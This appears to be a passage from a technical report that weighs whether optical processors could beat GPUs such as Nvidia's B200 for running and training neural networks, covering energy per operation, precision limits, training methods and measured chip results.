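On these figures, an array would match the B200 at a size of about 46 × 46. McMahon is much more cautious and expects optical processors to need an *N* of more than about 10,000 before they offer an advantage in energy or throughput. Some of the difference comes from energy uses that the formula omits, such as holding the weights in place. *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (Dushaq, Tamalampudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heaters that usually set the delays in a mesh draw milliwatts of power. A heater that draws 1 milliwatt while its interferometer performs a billion MACs per second adds 1 pJ to each MAC, more than twice the B200's total per MAC. A larger array or batch doesn't reduce this added energy. The only ways to reduce it are to run the interferometer faster, send several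 wavelengths through it, or use a material that keeps its setting without power.

### Why precision is expensive

Light consists of photons, which arrive at a detector at random times. If a detector receives *n* photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about √*n*. This variation is called shot noise. The signal is therefore about √*n* times as large as the noise. To tell apart the 2ᵇ levels of a *b*-bit number, a detector needs a ratio of roughly 2ᵇ, which means that it needs about

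*n* ≈ 2²ᵇ

photons for each output. One extra bit takes four times as much light.

A photon of infrared light at 1,550 nanometres, a standard wavelength in telecommunications, carries about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. An 8-bit output needs about 65,500 photons, or 0.0084 pJ, which is negligible when divided among the 4,096 multiplications that contribute to the output. But a 16-bit output needs 4.3 billion photons, or 550 pJ, which is 0.13 pJ per MAC even with *N* = 4,096 and 8.6 pJ with *N* = 64. These are minimums for the light that reaches the detector. The processor uses more energy than this because lasers and optical components lose some of it. Hamerly and colleagues allow for up to a tenfold loss in total.

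A converter's power also depends on its precision, doubling with each extra bit in the standard model that Zhu and colleagues use, so 16-bit conversion takes 256 times as much energy as 8-bit conversion. Applying this to the best row of the table raises the total from 0.0015 pJ per MAC to 0.51 pJ, including the light. The B200 needs about 0.89 pJ for a 16-bit MAC, since it runs at half its 8-bit speed. Doubling the precision therefore doubles the GPU's energy use but multiplies the optical processor's by about 350, which cuts the optical advantage from 300-fold to less than twofold. A tenfold loss of light would eliminate the remaining advantage.

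Optical processors therefore work at low precision, typically 4 to 8 bits. McMahon considers more than 10 bits difficult to achieve on any analog computer. In *Beyond Silicon*, a survey of neural networks built from unconventional materials, Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) also expect noise to keep most practical analog systems below 32-bit precision.

Trained neural networks tolerate low precision well. Hamerly and colleagues simulated small networks that recognise handwritten digits and found that one with layers of 1,000 neurons needed only half a photon to one photon per MAC, while one with layers of 100 neurons needed five to ten. The larger network could use fewer photons because each of its outputs sums more products, so random errors partly cancel out. Anderson and colleagues found a similar tolerance in a small language model with 8-bit weights. Reducing its inputs to 5 bits and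 its outputs to 7 bits hardly changed its error, but reducing the outputs to 5 bits raised the error noticeably. Both results apply to running a model rather than training it.

### The projected hundredfold saving

The best-known estimate of what optical hardware could save comes from the same study of language models. The researchers examined whether a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, would still work on imprecise optical hardware, and how much energy it would use. Their prototype consisted of a smartphone display, a spatial light modulator and a camera. It was too small and slow to run a whole model, so they used it to run about 10,000 dot products from a trained Transformer. They averaged repeated measurements to remove random noise, leaving the equipment's systematic errors, and then added similar errors to a digital simulation of the full model. The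 simulated model predicted text almost as well as it did without the errors.

They then calculated the energy that a much larger optical system would use for models of different sizes. For small models, it saved no energy compared with Nvidia's A100, a GPU released in 2020. For a model with 530 billion parameters, the optical system used about 140 times less energy, and for a hypothetical one with 4 quadrillion parameters, about 8,500 times less. They assumed that the A100 used 0.3 pJ per MAC. The method used above for the B200 gives about 1.3 pJ for the A100, so their baseline favors the GPU and is still reasonable for newer chips.

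The component energies listed earlier largely explain the result. If an input and an output together take about 20 pJ, an array with *N* = 10,000 uses 0.002 pJ per MAC, 150 times less than the GPU's 0.3 pJ. The saving is smaller for attention, the part of a Transformer that compares tokens with one another. Both sets of numbers that attention multiplies depend on the text, so neither can stay in place as fixed weights, and the dot products are short. With 128 numbers in each dot product and 2,048 tokens, attention would use about 0.075 pJ per MAC, only four times less than the GPU. Large models still benefit because they do most of their multiplications outside attention.

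The projection also depends on assumptions that no existing machine meets. It applies only to running a trained model, with each weight loaded once and kept loaded indefinitely. Holding 530 billion weights would take about 53,000 modulators with 10 million pixels each, not counting any allowance for negative numbers. The optical system would also need to multiply a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. The researchers judge that existing components are efficient enough, but that building a system with the required size, speed and efficiency is an open challenge.

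The 8,500-fold figure is less reliable than the hundredfold one because it assumes that holding the weights takes very little power. The same paper also gives a higher estimate of 5.6 microwatts per weight, which adds 0.00056 pJ to each MAC at one multiplication every 0.1 nanoseconds. This alone would limit the saving to about 540-fold, however large the model. For an array with *N* = 10,000, the saving would fall only from about 150-fold to about 115-fold.

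GPUs will also improve while engineers develop optical hardware. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold gain in the energy efficiency of electronic AI hardware every seven years. If that continues, an optical processor that takes ten years to build would compete with chips about 27 times as efficient as those available when work began, and a hundredfold advantage would shrink to about fourfold. This calculation understates the optical advantage because better converters and memory would help the optical processor too. Anderson and colleagues estimate that halving the energy used for conversion and using 4-bit numbers would roughly double the optical advantage.

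McMahon reaches similar conclusions about the required array size, but he co-authored the projection and relies partly on it. Dushaq and colleagues repeat the claim that the advantage grows with model size, but they use energy data from the same study.

Zhu and colleagues separately simulated three designs with the same settings, including the energy used by lasers, converters and memory. The most efficient, a crossbar in which fast modulators supply both inputs and weights, used less energy per operation than the B200. Interferometer meshes and microring banks had heavy overheads from conversion, data movement and control. The result is encouraging because the simulated arrays were only 8 × 8, with 12 wavelengths, so saving energy may not require an enormous array. But it was simulated rather than measured on a chip, and some of the same researchers developed both the simulator and the winning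 design.

Two other papers from 2026 are less favourable. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* compares 32 × 32 arrays of digital and analog electronics with a proposed optical design. The digital circuits used the least energy per operation, and the optical design's main advantage was throughput. In *LightMat-HP*, a combined optical and electronic system came close to the energy efficiency of Nvidia's RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card from 2021, but conversion was still a major bottleneck. Both designs are far smaller than the size at which the projection gives a hundredfold saving, so these results don't contradict it. However, they suggest that optical hardware has no general energy advantage at the sizes engineers can build today.

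### Size, drift and memory

Fitting a large enough array on a chip is hard because optical components are big. McMahon gives a density of about a million components per square centimetre, compared with 10 billion for transistors. The real disadvantage is smaller than the difference in density, since a single optical component can do a whole multiplication and heat prevents an electronic chip from switching more than a few per cent of its transistors at once. Even so, a 10,000 × 10,000 array needs at least 100 million components, which at that density would cover 100 square centimetres, about twelve times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one exposure.

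Existing meshes are far smaller. A 64 × 64 mesh performs 4,096 multiplications at a time, so at a billion cycles per second it does about 4,100 per nanosecond. A single GPU does more than a million. A 1,000 × 1,000 mesh at the same speed would roughly match one GPU, and the mesh would have to reach 10,000 × 10,000 to have a large lead in throughput.

Free-space systems have enough pixels, but liquid-crystal panels take milliseconds to change. At the speed Anderson and colleagues project, a processor could finish ten million matrix-vector products in one millisecond, so it would need a batch of about ten million just to spend as much time calculating as changing its weights. This is possible, since training batches can contain millions of tokens, but the hardware would still be idle half the time. Hamerly and colleagues' design avoids the delay by sending the weights as fast pulses.

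Analog devices also drift. A change in temperature alters the delay in an interferometer or the wavelength at which a ring responds, and heat from one component can disturb its neighbours. Components also differ slightly as manufactured, and in a mesh the resulting errors can build up as light passes from one interferometer to the next. The processor has to measure and correct these errors, which takes time and electronics. Phase-change materials can hold a weight without using power, but they wear out with repeated switching, which is a particular problem in training.

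An optical processor also depends on electronic memory. Anderson and colleagues assume that accessing off-chip memory takes 1 pJ per bit, so fetching an 8-bit weight takes 8 pJ before any conversion. No practical optical memory yet exists that could store intermediate results and avoid this traffic. Electronics also perform the nonlinear steps between matrix multiplications, because silicon's response to light is nearly linear at the low power levels a compact chip can use. These steps involve little arithmetic, but doing them electronically sends the numbers through the converters again at every layer.

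Work that stays in electronics limits the total gain. If a new device takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *s* times as cheaply, the whole task becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

provided that the rest costs the same as before. Dushaq and colleagues put the share of neural-network computation that consists of matrix-vector multiplication at about 90%. If the same share applied to costs, making those multiplications 100 times cheaper would reduce a bill of $100 to $10.90, a gain of 9.2 times. Making them free would only raise the gain to ten. To reach the 54-fold improvement that would count as a discontinuity at the recent rate of progress, the new device would have to take over more than 98% of the total cost, including memory, networking and servers.

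### Does saving energy matter if electricity is cheap?

Energy made up only about 9% of the cost of a final training run in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, so a lower electricity bill alone would save little. But heat also limits how much work a chip can do, and Zhu and colleagues regard power, rather than the number of transistors, as the main limit on the performance of electronic hardware. If each multiplication gave off less heat, a chip of the same size could do more of them per second. The hardware cost of each multiplication would then fall too, which could save far more than the lower electricity bill. To benefit from this, an optical chip has to fit in enough multipliers. A 64 × 64 mesh that did a few hundred times less work than a GPU would have to cost a few hundred times less to match the GPU's price-performance, however little energy it used.

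At a data centre that can't get more electricity, the benefit depends on how much of its power goes to matrix multiplication. Suppose half does. Hardware that did the multiplications with a hundredth of the energy would cut the energy needed per unit of computation to 50.5% of its former level, so the site could do 1.98 times as much computation. But the operator would have to buy nearly twice as much hardware to do it. If the new hardware cost the same per unit of computation as the old, and energy was 9% of the original cost, the operator would pay 1.89 times as much in total, and the price of each operation would fall by only about 4.5%.

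That extra computation could still be worth far more than the saving on the electricity bill. At the recent rate of progress in price-performance, a chip loses about a third of its value in a year. Leaving an accelerator idle for a year while waiting for a grid connection therefore costs its owner much more than the electricity it would have used. Developers who are short of power might pay a high price for efficient hardware, and they could be the first buyers of optical processors even if the processors did not make computation cheaper elsewhere.

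If high-bandwidth memory, rather than power, is the scarcest resource, an optical processor that needs as much of this memory as a GPU does would add little to the world's supply of compute, even if it used hardly any electricity.

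## Can a neural network be trained on optical hardware?

Researchers have trained very small neural networks with nearly all the arithmetic done on an optical chip, and have used light for a small part of the training of a billion-parameter model. None of these experiments clearly showed that optical hardware can train a network to a given accuracy at a lower cost than a GPU. Training demands more of analog hardware than running a finished model does. The hundredfold energy saving Anderson and colleagues projected applies only to running models.

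### What training adds

Suppose that *X* is a table of the inputs to one layer, with a row for each token, and *W* is the layer's matrix of weights. The forward pass calculates the outputs, *Y* = *XW*. The backward pass starts from a table *G*, which holds the gradient for each output, meaning how much a small change in that output would alter the error. It needs two more matrix products:

gradient for the inputs = *GW*ᵀ

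gradient for the weights = *X*ᵀ*G*

The symbol ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns swap places. Each of the three products is about a third of the work. If light did the forward product at no cost and electronics did the other two as before, the total cost of the multiplications would fall by a factor of only 1.5. If two of the three products became 100 times cheaper, the total would fall by a factor of 2.9.

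The gradient for the weights uses *X* again, so the computer has to keep every layer's inputs until the backward pass reaches that layer. In GPT-3, for example, each of the 96 layers takes in 12,288 numbers per token. For 4,000 tokens, storing one set of inputs per layer takes about 9.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A computer that only runs the model can discard most of these numbers as soon as the next layer has used them. Because there is no practical optical memory, an optical processor used for training has to convert the inputs to digital form and store them electronically.

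Gradients also vary widely in size. Digital chips handle this with floating-point numbers, which each have their own exponent, so very small values keep their precision. In an analog signal, all the values share one scale. If a processor can distinguish only 256 levels, a gradient 1,000 times smaller than the largest one looks the same as zero. Systematic errors can do more harm than random noise, which partly cancels out over many examples and steps. For example, a detector that always reads slightly high can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step.

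Weights need more precision during training than most optical devices can hold. An 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 can only change in steps of about 0.008, but a single update may be as small as 0.0001, so the device would round it away. A digital computer therefore usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, adds the small updates to it and uses it to reprogram the device.

The larger the batch, the less this reprogramming reduces the energy saving. Suppose a developer splits a batch of 4 million tokens among 1,000 copies of the model, so each copy processes 4,000 tokens before its weights change. Based on Anderson and colleagues' component figures, fetching a weight from memory and converting it takes about 18 pJ, or 0.0045 pJ for each of the 4,000 MACs that use it. An array with *N* = 10,000 needs about 0.002 pJ per MAC for its inputs and outputs. Together these come to 0.0065 pJ per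 MAC, which reduces the advantage over the B200's 0.44 pJ from about 220-fold to about 70-fold.

Devices that change their weights slowly lose far more. At the speed Anderson and colleagues project, a liquid-crystal panel that needed new weights after every 4,000 tokens would spend more than 99.9% of its time changing them. It would be no better at calculating the weight gradient, because *X* and *G* both change with every batch, so neither can stay in place. A crossbar like the one Zhu and colleagues simulated is better suited to this calculation, because fast modulators supply both *X* and *G*.

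### Training with a digital model of the device

Fischer and colleagues report that most researchers avoid these problems by training on an ordinary computer. Engineers simulate the optical device, train the simulation with backpropagation and set the device's physical weights to the resulting values. They then have to calibrate the device, because manufacturing flaws and stray heat make it behave differently from the simulation. Adding random noise during training can make the finished model more tolerant of these differences.

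The device does none of the training, so this method can't make training cheaper. Simulating the hardware takes extra computation, which usually makes training much less efficient, according to the review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

Physics-aware training runs the forward pass on the device. The input travels through the real hardware, and a detector measures the output. A digital computer calculates the error from this measurement, uses a simulation of the device to estimate how each setting affected the error, and adjusts the real device's settings. The simulation doesn't have to be exact, because the error comes from the real output and the estimated gradient only needs to point in roughly the right direction. But the digital computer still does the whole backward pass, so even if the forward pass cost nothing,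 the total cost of the multiplications would fall by at most a third.

Logan Wright and colleagues introduced the physics-aware method in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), which *Nature* published in 2022. They trained an optical, a mechanical and an electronic system. The optical one sent laser pulses through a crystal that doubles the frequency of light. Together with trained digital layers, it classified about 97% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with roughly 90% for the digital layers alone. The experiment tested how well the method learned and did not show that it made training cheaper. Momeni and colleagues also mention a 10,000-parameter system trained with this method.

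### Measuring gradients with light

Light can also do the backward pass. If light travels backwards through an interferometer mesh, the mesh multiplies it by the transposed matrix, so the settings that calculate *XW* can also calculate *GW*ᵀ. In *Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation* (Hughes, Minkov and colleagues, 2018), researchers at Stanford University worked out how to measure the gradient for every adjustable element as well. In a mesh, these elements are phase shifters, which delay the light slightly. The method takes three measurements for each training example:

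1. Send the input forwards and record the brightness at every phase shifter.
2. Send the error backwards from the outputs and record the brightness again.
3. Send the input forwards together with a time-reversed copy of the error wave, and record the brightness of the combined light.

If the two waves at a phase shifter have amplitudes *a* and *b* and differ in phase by an angle *φ*, their combined brightness is *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos *φ*. Subtracting the first two readings leaves

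2*ab* cos *φ*

which is proportional to the gradient for that phase shifter. The same three measurements give the gradients for all the phase shifters at once, however many there are.

Hughes and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. Pai, Sun and colleagues carried it out on a silicon chip in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks* (*Science*, 2023). They trained a three-layer, four-port network on simple classification tasks. A general four-port mesh has 16 adjustable phases, so three layers have about 48. The network's test accuracy was above 94%, similar to a digital simulation's. Light did the matrix products and produced the gradients, while a digital computer handled the nonlinear steps. The researchers projected the energy use of larger systems but did not show a saving on the chip. Pai told Laser Focus World, in *Photonic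 neural network chip makes calculations a breeze*, that scaling up would need better control of the chip, because the heaters that set its phases are slow, use a lot of energy and disturb one another.

The measurements could also cancel the energy saving. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) explains that the method requires monitoring the light throughout the network at every training step, with a camera or detectors on the chip. An *N*-port mesh has about *N*² phase shifters and does about *N*² multiplications per pass. Running a finished model takes only *N* readings, one at each output, but training takes about *N*² readings for each measurement. If the electronics converted every reading separately, there would be at least one conversion for every multiplication. Pai and colleagues evaluated a possible solution, which keeps the gradient measurements and updates in analog form.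 The training method also requires a circuit that loses no light or loses it evenly, which becomes harder to build as the mesh grows.

Later experiments moved more of the training onto the chip. In *Towards fully integrated photonic backpropagation training and inference*, Ashtiani and Idjadi (2023) used a small disc-shaped modulator to produce two common nonlinear functions and their gradients. A simulation using the measured results classified more than 97% of handwritten digits correctly. The same researchers and a colleague at Nokia Bell Labs then built a complete system, described in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. The system did all the linear and nonlinear calculations on one photonic chip. They trained it on two small classification tasks, and it matched an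 ideal digital model despite normal manufacturing variations.

*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which the same optical core did all three types of matrix product. The core is a 16 × 16 array that represents numbers as brightness but can still handle negative values, which gradients require. Its designers also built the nonlinear steps into the processor. They trained a two-layer network, in 80 passes through 200 examples, on a noisy version of XOR, a textbook problem of recognising whether two inputs differ. The experiment shows that light can do every matrix product that training needs, though the task was so small that an ordinary laptop can learn it in well under a second.

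### Random feedback and the largest optical experiment

Direct feedback alignment replaces most of the backward pass with a simpler operation. In backpropagation, the error signal for a layer depends on the signal for the layer after it. For a single token, with *δ*ₗ as the error signal for layer *l* and *g*′ as the slope of the layer's nonlinear function, the rule is

*δ*ₗ = (*W*ₗ₊₁ᵀ *δ*ₗ₊₁) × *g*′

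Direct feedback alignment instead multiplies the error at the end of the network, *e*, by a fixed random matrix *T*ₗ:

*δ*ₗ = (*T*ₗ *e*) × *g*′

The random signal is a poor guide to the right update at first, but as training continues, the weights of the forward pass change in a way that makes it useful. All the layers can receive their signals at once, and nobody needs to know the random numbers as long as they stay roughly the same. An optical device can therefore use light scattering through a cloudy material as its random matrix, with no weights to load. The drawback is lower accuracy, especially in convolutional and recurrent networks.

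Filipovich, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon Photonic Architecture for Training Deep Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, proposed a microring chip for direct feedback alignment. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using the results of MACs done on a real chip. They project that their full design would use less than 1 pJ per MAC, but the B200 already uses about 0.44 pJ at peak speed.

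In the largest experiment of this kind, the French company LightOn and its academic partners trained a Transformer with 1.07 billion parameters on film dialogue (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*). In their optical unit, a panel of about a million tiny mirrors imprints the network's error on a laser beam. The beam passes through a scattering medium, and a camera records the resulting pattern. Each mirror can only be on or off, so the researchers rounded every error value to −1, 0 or 1 and made four passes for each multiplication.

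Light did only the random multiplication. A GPU did the forward pass, calculated the gradients for the weights and ran ordinary backpropagation inside each of the model's 40 blocks. The optical signal reached the end of every block except the last, and about 330 million parameters received it directly. The model learned, but more slowly than one trained with backpropagation, and its text lacked logical connections. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 hours for backpropagation in the same configuration. The researchers limited the model to 24 tokens of context to keep the training time down.

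Measured at the wall socket, the optical unit drew about 27 watts. The computer drew 474 watts on average while training and 77 watts while waiting for the optical unit. Even if the computer had spent all 20 hours waiting, the optical run would have used about 2.1 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 0.95 for two hours of backpropagation at 474 watts.

The optical unit has an advertised peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. That looks far better than a GPU, but Wang and colleagues themselves say the figures aren't directly comparable, because the unit works at low precision and its random matrix can't be programmed. The unit also reaches that peak only when it multiplies lists of about a million numbers. In the language experiment, the lists had about 2,000 numbers, and the unit did only 6 billion operations per second, about 1/250,000 of its peak.

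The method did better on climate data, where the inputs and outputs contain tens of thousands of numbers. A Transformer with 134 million parameters learned to predict surface temperatures about as well with optical feedback as with backpropagation. A simpler network with 1.3 billion parameters performed much better with optical feedback than with backpropagation. But the researchers had chosen training settings that suited the optical method, so this is not good evidence that optical feedback is more accurate.

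The optical unit saved time or energy only for very large networks. For a network with 100 layers of 4,200 neurons, each training example took 26.1 joules with backpropagation, 21.6 with direct feedback alignment on the GPU alone and 19.6 with direct feedback alignment and the optical unit. The total saving was 25%, but over two-thirds of it came from the change of algorithm. The researchers compared energy over a fixed number of steps, so a method that needs more steps to reach the same accuracy would lose some or all of this advantage. They also acknowledge that direct feedback alignment generally does worse than backpropagation for the same amount of GPU computation.

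Researchers at the University of Tokyo and the Japanese company NTT have since developed a version that avoids measuring most of a system's intermediate states. The New Indian Express reports in *New AI framework could cut energy use in computing* that they demonstrated it on an optical system and in simulations, where it performed about as well as more complex networks with much less computation. They have not tested it on large language models.

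### Training without a backward pass

The simplest way to train an unknown device is to change one weight slightly, measure the effect on the error, and repeat this for every weight. A faster variant changes all the weights at once by small random amounts, measures the error, then measures it again with the opposite changes. These two forward passes give a rough gradient for every weight, but each estimate is noisy because the difference in error combines the effects of all the weights. Momeni and colleagues estimate that training with either method takes roughly N times as long as backpropagation, where N is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that would outweigh any plausible gain from faster hardware.

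These methods can work well for small networks or for final adjustments. In *Single-chip photonic deep neural network with forward-only training*, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) trained a chip with three layers of six neurons to recognise spoken vowels. The chip did both the matrix products and the nonlinear steps with light, and its 92.5% accuracy was close to a digital computer's. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026) combined random changes with digital training. Their network of 1,796 parameters recognised 97.45% of handwritten digits when run digitally, and 94.49% after they transferred it to a simulated optical chip with realistic flaws and made 500 rounds of adjustments. They calculate that the chip would be 220 to 330 times as energy-efficient as a GPU, but this figure applies to classifying single images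 after training.

Another approach trains each layer on its own objective, so no error signal has to pass back through the network. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One forward pass uses correct examples and the other uses incorrect ones, and each layer learns to respond to them differently. Researchers have tested methods of this type with sound, microwaves and light. Momeni and colleagues think it is far from clear that such methods can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

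*Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (Xue et al., 2024) describes a way to get gradients by sending the error forwards through an optical system. If the system has the right symmetry, it transforms light the same way in both directions. The researchers could therefore send the data and then the error through it in the same direction, and calculate the gradient from the two measured light fields. They reported networks with millions of parameters that were as accurate as an ideal simulation. The method avoids the many trials that random changes need, but it depends on this symmetry.

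Russian researchers have applied random changes to a larger language model by limiting them to a few layers. CNews' *Новый алгоритм позволит обучать ИИ на энергоэффективных фотонных и нейроморфных процессорах* (2026) describes their method, Astralora. It estimates the updates for an optical layer from random changes to its settings, and uses a small digital model of the layer to carry the error back to the rest of the network. The trained model had 417 million parameters and got results close to those of a fully digital version. But the researchers simulated the optical layers on a digital computer, so the experiment didn't test the speed, energy use or reliability of optical hardware.

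The largest claimed savings come from proposals in which the physical system also updates the parameters. In Hamiltonian echo backpropagation, one wave carries the data and another carries the trainable parameters through a nonlinear material. The device adds an error signal to the data wave and sends time-reversed copies of both waves back. When the parameter wave returns, its shape has changed in the direction that lowers the error, without any signal conversion or digital calculation of gradients. Momeni and colleagues write that training through physical dynamics could use 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. Hamiltonian echo backpropagation needs an almost lossless material, and none of the experiments above comes close to using the method.

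### The distance to a frontier training run

Momeni and colleagues, several of whom build optical processors, believe that physical hardware could eventually train models 1,000 times larger than current ones, but say that no method of training such hardware has yet matched backpropagation in both scale and performance. Their ideal method would work without a mathematical model of the device, save time and energy at equal accuracy, and tolerate noise, drift and differences between copies of the device. No known method fully meets any of these requirements. They expect commercial success to require hardware thousands or even millions of times as energy-efficient as digital electronics, because digital chips keep improving and have an established industry behind them. The 2026 chips are much more complete than earlier ones but still tiny.

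The LightOn experiment can be roughly compared with frontier training. The model made two passes through 1.2 million tokens, with a 24-token context for each token, so it processed about 58 million tokens in total. For a model with 1.07 billion parameters, the standard approximation gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The optical unit did 6 billion operations per second for 20 hours, or at most 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is about 0.1% of the arithmetic. The table compares this with three digital runs, using Epoch AI's estimates for AlexNet and xAI's Grok 4, and the standard approximation for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

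| Training run | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| LightOn experiment, light only | – | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| LightOn experiment, including the GPU | 1.07 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training Grok 4 took more than a billion times as many operations as the whole optical experiment, and about a trillion times as many as the optical unit performed. Comparing parameters greatly understates this gap. Kimi K2 has only about 1,000 times as many parameters as the model in the experiment, but the GPU performed nearly all of the experiment's operations, and most of the model's parameters never received the optical signal directly.

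The gap in operations doesn't measure how efficient optical hardware is, because the researchers used one optical unit for less than a day, while a frontier developer uses many thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. The experiment's small size also doesn't rule out rapid growth. AlexNet used about as much computation as the LightOn experiment, and the largest training runs grew about a billionfold over the following 13 years. But AlexNet's two GPUs already did almost all of its training and were mass-produced, programmable chips. Optical hardware would first have to take over most of the training computation.

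The comparison also can't show how accurate optical training would be at a larger scale. Direct feedback alignment was less accurate than backpropagation on language even with a billion parameters, and nobody has tested backpropagation on an optical chip with a network that large. A direct test would be to train the same model to the same accuracy on both kinds of hardware and measure the total time and electricity used, including by the memory, converters and controlling computer.

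## How do the best optical processors compare with current GPUs?

The optical processors with the best-documented measurements are much slower than a current GPU, and none has shown better energy efficiency across a whole working system. The most capable, which the company Lightmatter described in *Nature* in 2025, has about 1/34 the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's B200. The figures that put some optical chips far ahead of a GPU are either projections for larger machines or counts of operations that are hard to compare with a GPU's.

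Chip designers usually quote speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), counting each multiply-accumulate (MAC) as two operations. The B200's peak is about 4,500 TOPS with 8-bit numbers (4.5 TOPS per watt) and 2,250 TOPS with 16-bit numbers (2.25 TOPS per watt).

### Processors that run trained models

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips with about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. Four optical cores each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix, and electronic chips control them. The package performs 65.5 TOPS using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or 0.82 TOPS per watt. The B200 is 2.7 times as efficient with 16-bit numbers and 5.5 times as efficient with 8-bit numbers.

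To preserve accuracy, the processor splits its numbers into blocks and gives each block a shared exponent, set by the largest value in the block. Light only has to represent each number relative to that maximum. An amplifier strengthens the output before it reaches the converter, so that small differences between values are not lost. The amplification may push the largest values out of range, so the designers have to choose it carefully. Lightmatter calls this a 16-bit format, but the light itself doesn't necessarily carry 16 bits of precision.

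The method works well on small models. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. If the digital version classified 95% of the pictures correctly, the optical version would manage about 93%. The model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters and needed no retraining. The processor also ran the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes the results as a match for electronic chips in raw performance, which is fair for accuracy but not for speed.

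The 65.5 TOPS also seems to be a theoretical peak. The four cores contain 65,536 multipliers, which would reach exactly that speed if each did 500 million MACs per second without a pause. If Lightmatter counted a MAC as one operation instead of two, the true figure would be 131 TOPS, and the B200 would still be 17 times faster with 16-bit numbers. GPUs don't sustain their peak either, but a B200 at 40% utilisation would still deliver about 900 TOPS.

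The analog optical computer that Microsoft built with academic and industrial partners is much smaller. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with 16 tiny light-emitting diodes, 16 detectors and 256 weights at 9-bit precision. Light does the matrix multiplication, and analog electronics do the nonlinear steps. The signal circulates between them, and a converter reads it only after it stops changing. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, which gives a peak of about 0.026 TOPS.

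The researchers trained small models on an ordinary computer and ran them on the optical machine. The machine gave the same labels as a digital simulation for 99.8% of the images in two simple classification tests. But most of the parameters were in a digital layer that reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16. With nine trips through the optical matrix per image, light did only about 15% of the multiplications. The sustained speed was also far below the peak. Nine trips take 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers recorded the output for about 36 times as long, 6.4 microseconds, to reduce noise.

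### A processor that is fast at small problems

Lightelligence's Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine (PACE) can beat GPUs by a wide margin at one kind of task, solving Ising problems. These involve choosing one of two states for each of many interacting elements to minimise some function of all the states. PACE takes a set of binary inputs, each a light beam that is either on or off, and multiplies them by a 64 × 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds, with an average precision of 7.61 bits. Its electronics then compare each output with a threshold to produce the next set of inputs, and the process repeats until the values settle.

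Dumé reports that PACE can solve such a problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, put the advantage at about 100 times. According to *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute*, by the analyst firm TechInsights, the company earlier claimed 117 times the speed of an Nvidia RTX 3080, a gaming GPU. TechInsights adds that Lightelligence chose the Ising problem because it needs much less software than running AI models.

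These comparisons measure latency, the time to finish one small calculation. If PACE takes 5 nanoseconds and is 500 times faster, the GPU takes 2.5 microseconds. In that time a B200 at peak speed could do about 11 billion operations, but one multiplication by a 64 × 64 matrix takes only 8,192. The GPU is slow because it can't spread such a small task over its thousands of circuits, and each step has a fixed delay. Training processes millions of tokens at once, so throughput matters far more than latency. At one of these matrix multiplications every 3 nanoseconds, PACE does about 2.7 trillion operations per second, roughly 1/1,600 of the B200's 8-bit peak.

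### Newer and larger designs

Some of the optical processors reported in 2026 are complete systems that handle only tiny matrices, while others are large arrays that are not yet complete systems. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, a paper from April 2026, describes a complete system in a standard server rack, built around a chip with nine inputs and three outputs. The system classified 98.1% of handwritten digits correctly but only 72.0% of the photographs in CIFAR-10.

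*General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip called DUET that can multiply two sets of changing numbers, including negative ones. The researchers used it for image classification, medical images and a Transformer that generates content. Each cell of the chip calculates a dot product of only four pairs of numbers, and the experiment ran at 12,500 steps per second because it relied on slow heaters, so one cell did about 100,000 operations per second. The paper projects that a scaled-up version would reach 9.52 TOPS per watt with fixed weights and 4.60 when both sets of numbers change. The second case is closer to what training needs, and there the chip would only match the B200's efficiency.

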